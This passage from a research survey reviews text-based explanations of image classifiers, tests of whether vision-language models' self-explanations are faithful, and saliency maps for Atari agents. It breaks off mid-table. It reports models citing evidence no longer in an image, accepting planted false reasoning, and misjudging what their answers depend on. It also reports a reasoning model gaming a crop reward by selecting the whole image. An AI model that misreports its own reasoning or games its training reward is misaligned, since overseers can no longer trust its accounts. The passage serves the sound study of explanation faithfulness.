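TextCAM needs no aligner. Class activation mapping (CAM) already gives each feature map a weight for the class, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, give each feature map a meaning as well. For feature map $j$, they collect the images that activate it most and least, and compute CLIP's embeddings of both groups. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the groups. The explanation of class $c$ is a weighted sum of these directions:

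$$T_c(x) = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j(x)\, p_j$$

where $w_j^c$ is the CAM weight and $a_j(x)$ is the feature map's average activation. With the cat's numbers from before, the cushion direction gets a weight of 0 × 4 = 0 and the whisker direction 3 × 1 = 3. Unlike FaithTrace's influence, this weight is zero when the feature is absent.

TextCAM then looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to approximately $T_c$. If the columns of $E$ are the word embeddings and $\omega$ holds their weights, it solves

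$$\min_{\omega \ge 0}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|T_c - E\omega\|^2 + \alpha\|\omega\|_1 + \beta\,\omega^\top G\,\omega$$

The second term keeps the number of words small. The third uses the similarities between different words, contained in $G$, to avoid choosing synonyms. TextCAM can also divide the feature maps among the chosen words and draw a separate heatmap for each word. For a photo of an American egret, the heatmaps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different regions.

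Words can identify which property of an object a classifier uses, which a saliency map may not show. Zhao and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes with two classifiers trained on the same underlying features, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. In their examples, the Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both highlighted the object. TextCAM named the shape for the shape classifier and the color for the color classifier in all 100 test images for each. The researchers knew the right answer because color and shape varied independently. But there were only six candidate words, including two for a distracting yellow cylinder, so the test was far easier than finding an unknown cause among thousands of words.

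In another experiment, most of the training cubes were blue, most balls red and most cylinders yellow, so a shape classifier learned to rely partly on color. Switching off 175 color features, out of 2,048 features in total, raised its accuracy on color-balanced images from 76% to 84%, and TextCAM's words shifted from colors to shapes. The shift in words is some evidence of faithfulness, although features that are switched off drop out of TextCAM's sum automatically. The researchers found the color features with a separate classifier trained on color labels, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that TextCAM can find such features itself.

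With the original CAM, the product $w_j^c a_j$ is proportional to the feature map's exact contribution to the logit. The names given to feature maps are less certain. If every image that strongly activates a feature map shows a grebe on a lake, TextCAM can't distinguish a response to the grebe from a response to the lake.

### Describing a single internal feature

Researchers who interpret SAEs face the same ambiguity, because they usually describe a feature from the images that activate it most. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead activated features artificially. They gave a VLM a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the image encoder's activity at every position, and had the language model describe the image. This technique, called steering, requires no aligner, because the language model is already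 trained to use the encoder's output. But it explains features of the VLM's own image encoder, not those of a separate classifier.

The researchers tested the descriptions by generating images from them and measuring how often such an image activated the feature more strongly than a random photo did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For the VLM Gemma 3, it happened 68% of the time with descriptions from steering, 79% with descriptions based on the most activating images with heatmaps, and 84% with a combination of both. Steering produced better descriptions with larger language models, so a poor description may be due to the language model's limits rather than an unclear feature.

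Steering confused objects with backgrounds less often than the image-based method did. For one feature, the model described a bird on a branch among blossoms when given the most activating images, but intertwining branches with dark berries when steered. Among the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most, Ferrando and colleagues counted 125 for which steering produced a description of background and the image-based method produced a description of an animal.

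Gu, Beattie and colleagues used pictures to show what a feature does. They made the feature stronger or weaker in the parts of a photo where it was active, and a decoder turned the altered representation back into an image. If $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $w_k$ its direction, the edit to a patch's representation $h$ is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

so $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. One feature was active in photos of birds with pale tails, and might have responded to the tail's color, its pose or the bird being in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white.

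The researchers then gave a language model evidence about a feature and two similar photos, and asked it to predict which photo activated the feature more. On bird photos, with one encoder, it was right 73.0% of the time after seeing images that activated the feature strongly and weakly, and 74.8% when it also had the reconstructions. In a smaller test, it was right 72.9% of the time with all the images but only 67.1% with a one-sentence description based on them, so the description had evidently lost some of the information. The edits were also imprecise. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a patch feature and passed the new picture through the encoder, the feature changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

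The idea of having a model describe its internal activity in words comes from work on language models. Ferrando and colleagues extended methods such as Patchscopes, which prompt a language model to describe its internal representations. Newer methods train language models to give better descriptions, which requires extra supervision. The researchers suggest trying this training with VLMs.

### Experimenting before writing

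Other systems test the classifier's behavior before writing an explanation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent built around a language model that can generate and edit images and run the classifier on them. SAIA proposes attributes that might matter and tests them. Once it reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two groups clearly enough, SAIA starts another round. For a teddy bear detector, it first concluded that educational settings raised the score, then found that the score depended on a child interacting with the bear.

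SAIA doesn't use the classifier's internal features, so its reports describe how the output depends on the input. They cover the classifier's general behavior, not why it assigned a particular label.

Li and colleagues tested the SAIA agent on 130 detectors with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score dropped unless the bird was on a beach. They measured how well SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores of new images, but don't report how often it found the planted attribute. The predictions improved over successive rounds and approached those made from the true description. When a language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods, it judged SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time for strong dependencies, where 50% would mean no difference.

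They give recovery counts for ten more detectors, each with two planted attributes. Five responded fully only when both attributes were present, and the other five responded fully to either one. MAIA is an earlier agent that doesn't check its own conclusions.

| Agent | Detectors requiring both attributes | Detectors requiring either attribute |
|---|---|---|
| SAIA | Found both in 4, one in 1 | Found both in 1, one in 1, neither in 3 |
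| MAIA | Found one in 4, neither in 1 | Found one in 2, neither in 3 |

Redundant evidence probably explains part of the difference, as it does when one region is masked at a time. If a detector responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, changing the material of a beach bench has no effect. For this detector, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. Even the successes may overstate how well SAIA works on ordinary classifiers, because the researchers defined most of the planted attributes with short phrases. A cause that is hard to put into words would be harder for a language model to guess.

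DEXTER, which Simone Carnemolla and colleagues introduced in 2025, also generates its own images, so it requires no collection of photos. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate a chosen class, and a language model then writes a report on what the pictures have in common. Like TEXTER's concept images, these pictures show what can strongly activate the class, which may differ from what determined a particular photo's label.

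When applied to existing models, SAIA reported that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers. Li and colleagues checked both claims on real photos. YOLOv8's average pedestrian score was 0.49 in photos with crosswalks and 0.07 in photos without them, while CLIP's teacher score was 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere. CLIP's difference is small, and the photos in each comparison may have differed in other ways. Editing only the crosswalk or the classroom in the same photo would be a stricter test.

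## When a vision-language model explains its own answer, is the explanation faithful?

A vision-language model (VLM) can label a bird as a western grebe and then, in the same conversation, give the bird's red eye as the reason. The same network produces both the label and the explanation. It can draw on the internal activity that produced the label as it writes, so the result could be a first-person explanation. But ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer, as Madsen and colleagues pointed out for language models.

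But the sentence makes a claim that researchers can check. If the model cites the red eye, they can change the eye in the photo and ask the question again.

### Editing the cited evidence

Explanation-driven counterfactual testing (EDCT) automates this check. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, describe the procedure:

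1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer. A language model lists the visual evidence that the explanation cites, such as the oval shape of a ball.
2. The language model writes an instruction to change that evidence and leave the rest of the scene alone, and an image editor carries it out. The result has to be physically possible, so a firefighter may hold a cello instead of a hose, but a firefighter made of water is ruled out.
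3. A program verifies the edit. It outlines the target object, aligns the two images and counts the changed pixels. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. A failed edit gets one retry.
4. The VLM receives the edited image and the original question, and again gives an answer and an explanation. A language model then judges both.

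The judge sets $a_i = 1$ if the new answer is consistent with edit $i$ and $e_i = 1$ if the new explanation is, and 0 otherwise. For $k$ edits, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i e_i$$

so an edit earns credit only if the answer and the explanation both pass. Ding and colleagues used up to two edits per image, with the second made on top of the first. In a driving scene, for example, the editor turned a red traffic light green and then replaced a gray car with a bicycle.

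In the paper's main example, a VLM cites the strings of a racket as the reason for its answer. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, like a paddle's. The VLM gives the same answer and still cites the strings, so $a$ and $e$ are both 0. If it had corrected its answer but still cited the strings, $a$ would be 1 and $e$ would be 0, and the edit would still score 0.

### Why an unchanged answer can be correct

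An earlier version of the test, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), required the output to change whenever the cited evidence did. This is too strict when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a VLM recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. If the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still the right answer. The 2026 version accepts that answer if the new explanation stops citing the headlights as evidence. The explanation may mention that they are missing or rely on the tires and windshield.

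This rule is fairer, but it makes the test easier to pass without a faithful explanation. Suppose a VLM answers "grebe" only because of the lake in the picture, but its explanation cites the bird's red eye. The editor turns the eye brown, and the VLM answers "grebe" again, this time citing the long white neck. The answer is right and the neck is visible, so the score is 1, although neither explanation mentioned the lake. A model that described every picture accurately could get a perfect score without reporting what its answers depended on.

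Ding and colleagues count a failure as evidence against faithfulness, but they take a pass to mean only that the edits revealed no inconsistency.

### Results on 300 questions

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs. Of these, 160 show everyday scenes and require general knowledge, 80 show driving scenes, and 60 test spatial reasoning, such as which way an object faces. The table gives the results for six VLMs. The answer and explanation columns cover the first edit, and the overall scores cover all edits.

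| Model | Answer consistent | Explanation consistent | Overall score | Overall score, spatial questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

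Even the best model failed on about four in ten edits. Every model's explanations did worse than its answers, so the models sometimes updated an answer while still citing evidence that was no longer in the image. In another example, the editor replaced a rugby ball with a round soccer ball, and the VLM still answered "rugby", citing the ball's oval shape.

The exact scores depend on which language model extracts the evidence and grades the responses. When Ding and colleagues replaced that model but kept the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Five runs with one configuration averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the top two models in the table. Still, the automated score agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other. It matched one in 86% of cases and the other in 88%, while the two people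 agreed on 88 of 100 edits.

### Poor sight or a false reason?

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the strongest models of December 2026. It's also unclear what caused the failures. The VLM that cited the missing strings may have failed to detect that they were gone, in which case its explanation could be a faithful report of a perceptual mistake. Or it may have detected the solid surface and cited strings anyway, because people usually associate rackets with strings. Asking whether the racket in the edited image has strings would help distinguish these cases, but EDCT doesn't include that question.

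Vision-language models still make visual mistakes often enough to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers according to one language model that classified them, and 72% according to a second. The most frequent problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

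More written reasoning helped little on visual tasks. The score was how often a model got all four variants of a question right on four attempts each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best five models made few errors, answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers had also selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so the mix of errors may not be typical. If the best models perceive edited images as reliably, misperception should cause fewer of their EDCT failures than it does for older models. But edited images may be harder because they are unusual. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted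 a false premise.

A model with good overall vision may also have specific weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception, which matters for a test that recolors objects.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) found failures that are hard to attribute to misreading the image. They studied ten open-weight VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering, and inserted one false sentence at the start of this reasoning, such as a claim that a black cap is red. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one, which showed that it could read the relevant detail.

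| Inserted sentence and evidence | Correct answers on everyday scenes |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence, image | 94% |
| False sentence, image | 50% |
| False sentence, written description in place of the image | 86% |

When given the image, the models adopted the false claim in 46% of their answers. Even when a model had originally given the correct answer a probability above 99%, it recovered from the false sentence only about half the time. Recovery was more common on charts (69%) and pictures of math problems (78%), where a false number is more likely to conflict with the rest of the evidence. The models that adopted the false claim still directed attention to the relevant object, but their reasoning almost never included any doubt about the claim.

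In these cases the written reasoning affected the answer, so it wasn't just a justification added afterward. But the experiment shows that a false sentence such as "the cap is red" can determine the answer even when the model can read the correct color from the image. A reader who sees that sentence will assume that the model got the color from the picture. The researchers wrote the false sentences themselves, so the results don't show how often a model's own reasoning contains such errors.

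### Zooming in without using the result

Some VLMs include pictures in their reasoning. They choose a region of the image, call a tool that enlarges it, and continue writing with the enlarged crop added to their input. The crop seems like an especially direct visual explanation because it shows where the model supposedly found its evidence.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested the written and visual parts separately on two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one experiment, another model inserted mistakes into the written reasoning while the crops stayed the same. In the other, the researchers replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image and kept the text. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, accuracy changed as follows:

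| Model | Mistakes inserted into the text | Crops replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 points | −1.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 points | −1.6 points |

Replacing the crops had effects too small to distinguish from chance. A judge model also found that DeepEyes' crops supported its answer in only 50% of cases, and Pixel-Reasoner's in only 26%.

These results are evidence that the crops didn't determine the answers, but they don't show that the models ignored the image, because the original photograph was always part of the input. The text the researchers kept may also have described what was in the original crop, in which case the model no longer needed the crop.

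Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which gave credit for zooming in without checking whether the crop was useful. They propose adding a term to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if another model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality reward $r_m$ is the average amount of image data per attempt in a group, divided by the amount in this attempt. If the average is 400 image tokens, an attempt that uses 200 gets $r_m = 2$, and one that uses 800 gets 0.5. Without the factor $r_m$, the model learned to select very large crops, even the whole image, which is always sufficient but doesn't single out any part of the image.

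After this training, the crops alone were enough to answer 76% of the questions, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops now lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but inserting mistakes into the text lowered it by 17.8 points. On a second benchmark with even larger images, replacing the crops still had a small average effect that was not significant. The training made the crops much better evidence for the answers, but the answers still depended mostly on the text.

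### Predicting the effect of a missing image

A VLM can also predict what it would answer given different inputs. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested such predictions by withholding either the image or the text. The model answered using what it had, predicted its answer with the missing part included, and stated whether the available part was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing part and compared the new answer with the prediction.

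The study tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two others presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. A fourth asked questions about driving scenes, with the six camera views split into two halves. The table gives median rates across models and conditions.

| Task | Predicted change in the answer | Actual change |
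|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0% | 7.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. On the mathematical tasks, answers changed because the models could not read the text and the picture equally well. Predicting no change was still sensible for these tasks, since both versions contain the same information.

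When a VLM stated that its evidence was insufficient, the statement was usually correct. On film genres, the answer changed after 78% of these warnings. But the models gave a warning in only 14% of the cases where the answer changed.

Some of the gap comes from the setup. A film's predicted and actual genres had to match exactly, and when the researchers accepted partial matches, the actual rate of change fell to 63%. The instructions also told the models they could repeat their current answer if the missing part would add nothing. Removing this hint raised the median predicted change on film genres from 10% to 32% for two models. Actual change still exceeded predicted change in most of the reworded tests.

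The models made similar mistakes about answers they had already given. After seeing both the plot and the poster, they indicated in 49% of cases that the plot alone would have produced the same genres and the poster alone would not. When the researchers removed each part in turn, this pattern occurred in only 26% of cases.

On the driving scenes, however, the models' statements fit human annotations well. When a statement named one half of the cameras as decisive, that half contained the annotated evidence 97% of the time. Removing each half in turn and checking which remaining half reproduced the answer gave the annotated half 87% of the time. Javadov and colleagues caution that a model can name the right cameras even if its answer didn't depend on them. Agreement with the annotations makes a statement plausible, while the removal test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. This part of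 the study used only 55 questions.

### Does asking for an explanation change the answer?

Javadov and colleagues also found that asking for a self-report changed some answers even when the inputs stayed the same, and lowered the open-weight models' performance by a median of 3.6 points. If asking for an explanation changes the answer, the explanation can at best describe how the model behaves when asked to explain itself.

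Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, measured this effect in image classification. Four VLMs classified new photos into two to four classes, such as dog breeds or flower species, given one or five labeled examples of each class. The models had to give either a label alone or a label with one of four kinds of explanation. The most demanding kind was a set of definitions and facts in description logic, a formal language in which a computer can check whether a conclusion follows.

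| What the model had to write | Average accuracy | Qwen3 VL 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Explanation in ordinary language | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| List of visual features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 96.2% |

Average accuracy fell as the explanations became more formal, though explanations written as an ordinary sentence barely lowered it. Most of the drop with description logic came from Qwen3 VL 8B, without which the average would have fallen by less than 1 point. The results support the claim that formal explanations can make classification harder for some models, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

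A model could label an image correctly and still explain it incorrectly. In one case, a model named the right flower but miscounted its petals. Labels tended to be correct when a judge rated the explanation as better at distinguishing the chosen class from the alternatives. This doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because the judge saw the explanation and the photo but had no information about what the label depended on.

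EDCT requests the explanation after the model has answered, so the explanation can't affect the original answer. But the model may then simply write something that supports the answer it has already given.

### Rewarding reasoning that draws on the right region

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tried to improve the reasoning itself by combining it with saliency maps. Their method traces how much each image patch contributes to the answer by way of the words in the written reasoning. If $A_{vt}$ holds the attention weights between image patches and reasoning words, and $A_{ta}$ those between reasoning words and answer words, the weights for the whole route are

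$$A_{va} = A_{vt}A_{ta}$$

For example, suppose the reasoning has two words, whose weights for the answer are 0.5 and 0.1. A patch with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 for these words scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21. Another patch, with weights 0.1 and 0.2, scores 0.07. The full method also accounts for how each patch's content affects the answer's logit, and it sets negative contributions to zero.

During training, the model receives one reward for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one equal to the share of the map's total that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant evidence. If the box contained only the first patch and the map used only the weights above, the last reward would be 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75.

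For a 7-billion-parameter VLM, training raised the share inside the boxes from 19.3% to 30.1% on test images. A comparison model trained without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so the reward probably accounts for only part of the gain. Average accuracy across nine benchmarks was also 1.5 points higher after training with the reward than after training without it.

By these numbers, the maps came closer to what people consider relevant, which makes them more plausible and perhaps also reflects a change in what the model relies on. This doesn't establish that the written reasoning became more faithful. The reward doesn't check whether the words match the contents of the box, so a sentence that names the wrong color could receive the full reward if it drew on the right patches. Training could also move the contributions that the map measures into the box while other parts of the computation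 still used the background. Editing the evidence inside the box, as EDCT does, would be a more direct test.

Gong and colleagues concede that their maps may not be the most faithful, because the maps count only direct contributions and leave out much of the network's processing. They chose this simplification because it adds almost no computation during training. In deletion tests on a smaller VLM, their map still did better than six other methods, including AttnLRP.

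Tracing a single step through the reasoning can miss important evidence, though. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which information about an officer's cap reaches the answer through several words, such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning moved it to 51st, and adding up all the paths moved it to 2nd.

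Existing methods also tend to rank text above images. When a VLM correctly counted two dogs, two of these methods ranked no image patch among the ten most important inputs. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by masking the whole image or the whole text, measuring how much less likely the original response becomes, and using that drop to rescale the scores. After this correction, seven of the top ten inputs were image patches. So a map that gives the image little weight is weak evidence that the model ignored the image.

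## What do saliency maps reveal about agents that act on what they see?

A classifier handles each photo separately, but an agent's action affects what it observes next. A move may earn a reward only hundreds of frames later, so the frame in which the agent makes it may not show the reason for it. Many agents also keep information from earlier frames in memory. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards such as points in a game, often produce two outputs: a policy, which determines the action, and an estimate of the situation's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A region of the screen may affect only one of these outputs.

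Much of the research uses Atari games, which are simple enough that people have firm ideas about what a good player should watch.

### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted the masking methods used on classifiers. They blurred one small spot of the screen and measured how much the agent's outputs changed. They chose blurring because a gray square would add a color and edges of its own, whereas blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain. If $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

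$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

The spot's importance to the policy is half the squared change in the logits of all the actions, and its importance to the value estimate is half the squared change in that estimate:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u - \pi'_u\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V - V')^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $V$ is the value estimate, and the primes mark the outputs after blurring. The agent had a memory, but only the current frame was blurred, so its record of earlier frames stayed intact. The researchers blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 forward passes. They drew the two maps over the video in different colors.

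### Agents with a planted cheat sheet

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents that did well for a bad reason. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, where one bright pixel showed an expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels. All the agents reached at least the human baseline score, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

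In Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for agents that had useful hints and the playing field for the control agents.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent with useful hints | Can't tell |
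|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

With the saliency maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the increase may come from watching a second time, although the students' comments mostly mentioned the highlighted dots. Without the maps, 68% said the cheating agent relied mainly on the ball, while with the maps, 68% said it relied mainly on the hint pixels.

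### Reading a strategy from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues then used the maps to work out the strategies of three strong agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets above it and keeps knocking out bricks by itself.

| Game | What the maps showed | What the researchers inferred |
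|---|---|---|
| Pong | Before the winning shot, the agent's own paddle is bright and the ball is not. After the shot, only the ball is bright. | The agent has learned a precise series of moves that beats this predictable opponent, so its strategy isn't robust. |
| Space Invaders | One alien becomes bright in the policy map before the agent shoots at it, and then in the value map. | The agent aims at individual aliens instead of firing into the crowd. |
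| Breakout | The far left of the wall becomes bright in the value map within 20 frames and stays bright for the next 70. | The agent switches into a "tunneling mode". |

The inferences are reasonable, but the maps alone don't establish them. In Pong, for instance, the agent may hardly need the ball in the current frame because its memory already holds the ball's path. As a first attempt to measure this, the researchers shrank the agent's memory values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, the change affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

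The maps also helped find faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for several weak agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents lost no reward when a ghost caught them.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps to study agents. Of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for agents, 11 used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behavior. Forty of the claims tried to explain the behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues had such evidence.

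In one of the three, maps for Ms. Pac-Man had suggested that an agent was memorizing positions, and the researchers tested this by placing an extra pellet next to its usual path. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated the moves it had made in training. Other claims were hard to test. One stated that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could think of no observation that would disprove it.

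"Exploratory Not Explanatory" proposes writing each claim about a saliency map in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. The claim then predicts what should happen to the map when the game changes. The experiments changed the games using ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. The game could in principle show a wall with its tunnel in another place, unlike the blurred spots that some saliency methods add to the image.

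They trained their own agents, without memory, and used three kinds of map: gradients, blurring, and masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the hypothesis was that bright bricks in the saliency map mean the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball toward it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole scene. The tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its location.

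This shows that when a saliency map highlights a tunnel, the agent can't necessarily recognize tunnels in general. It doesn't show what the 2018 agent had learned, because that was a different agent, which had a memory. The experiment also measured changes in the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball afterward.

In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The hypothesis was that the agent uses the score to track where it is on a familiar route. The experimenters altered the displayed score in four ways, running 50 games for each: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers at intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000.

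The agent earned less reward to varying degrees, usually because it died early, while the score's brightness followed nearly the same course as before. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. For blurring it was between −0.10 and −0.02, and for gradients it was below 0.29. (The paper's main text calls all but one of the object-masking correlations insignificant, whereas by the p-values in its appendix, all but one are significant. They are weak either way.)

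The saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since altering the score made the agent play worse. But the map looked almost the same whether the agent played well or badly, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's brightness and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the bright enemies closer or farther away. In maps made by object masking, the correlation between distance and brightness during ordinary play was positive for some enemies and negative for others. After the moves, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

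The results for blurring are more instructive. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter.

| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when experimenters moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues summarize this as no correlation, but in ordinary play every enemy showed a weak correlation in the expected direction. It mostly disappeared when the experimenters changed the distance themselves, so something that usually accompanies closeness, such as a part of the maze, may have caused it. A weak correlation remained for enemy 1, which had the most data.

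### Why the maps exposed the hints but not the tunnel strategy

In the hint-pixel experiment, the only question for the map was whether the agent's choice depended on the row of pixels at the top of the screen or on the playing field. Blurring each part and measuring the change in the agent's output answers that directly. The experimenters had planted the hints, so they knew what the pixels meant, and they had control agents whose hint pixels carried no information. The training setup made it clear that the agent had learned to copy the expert's move, so the map didn't have to show that.

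Concluding that the agent aims at tunnels requires knowing much more than which location matters to it. The same pixels are a gap in the wall, the far left of the screen, and a place where the ball has recently earned points. Blurring affects all three at once, so the map can't show which one matters, just as Grad-CAM couldn't distinguish a classifier of shapes from a classifier of colors when both relied on the same object. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels also covers tunnels it has never encountered. A map of one frame can suggest such a rule, but testing it requires moving the tunnel while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

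### Is the map about the action or the value?

Another problem is the 2018 formula itself, which adds up the changes in all the actions' logits. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) studied it on DQN agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. For each action, a DQN agent estimates the total reward to expect if it takes that action now, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

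Suppose the agent's estimates for three actions are 10, 9 and 8. Blurring the displayed score lowers all three by 1. The formula gives ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, although the agent still picks the same action. Blurring an enemy lowers only the first estimate, by 1.5, so the agent now picks the second action. The formula gives ½(1.5²) = 1.125. The displayed score therefore looks more important than the enemy, even though only blurring the enemy changed the agent's choice.

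Huber and colleagues applied the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for classifiers, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. When they randomized only the agent's output layer, maps made by blurring parts of the frame changed much less than maps made by covering parts with black squares. Replacing the blur with black hardly increased the maps' dependence on that layer, but scoring only the action the agent chose increased it far more.

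They also ran insertion tests. One version tracked the estimate for the chosen action, which largely reflects how promising the situation is overall. Another tracked the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's usual behavior in that situation. SARFA is a later method that looks for changes specific to the chosen action. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man, with higher numbers being better within each column.

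| Method | Estimate, starting from black | Advantage, starting from black | Estimate, starting from noise | Advantage, starting from noise |
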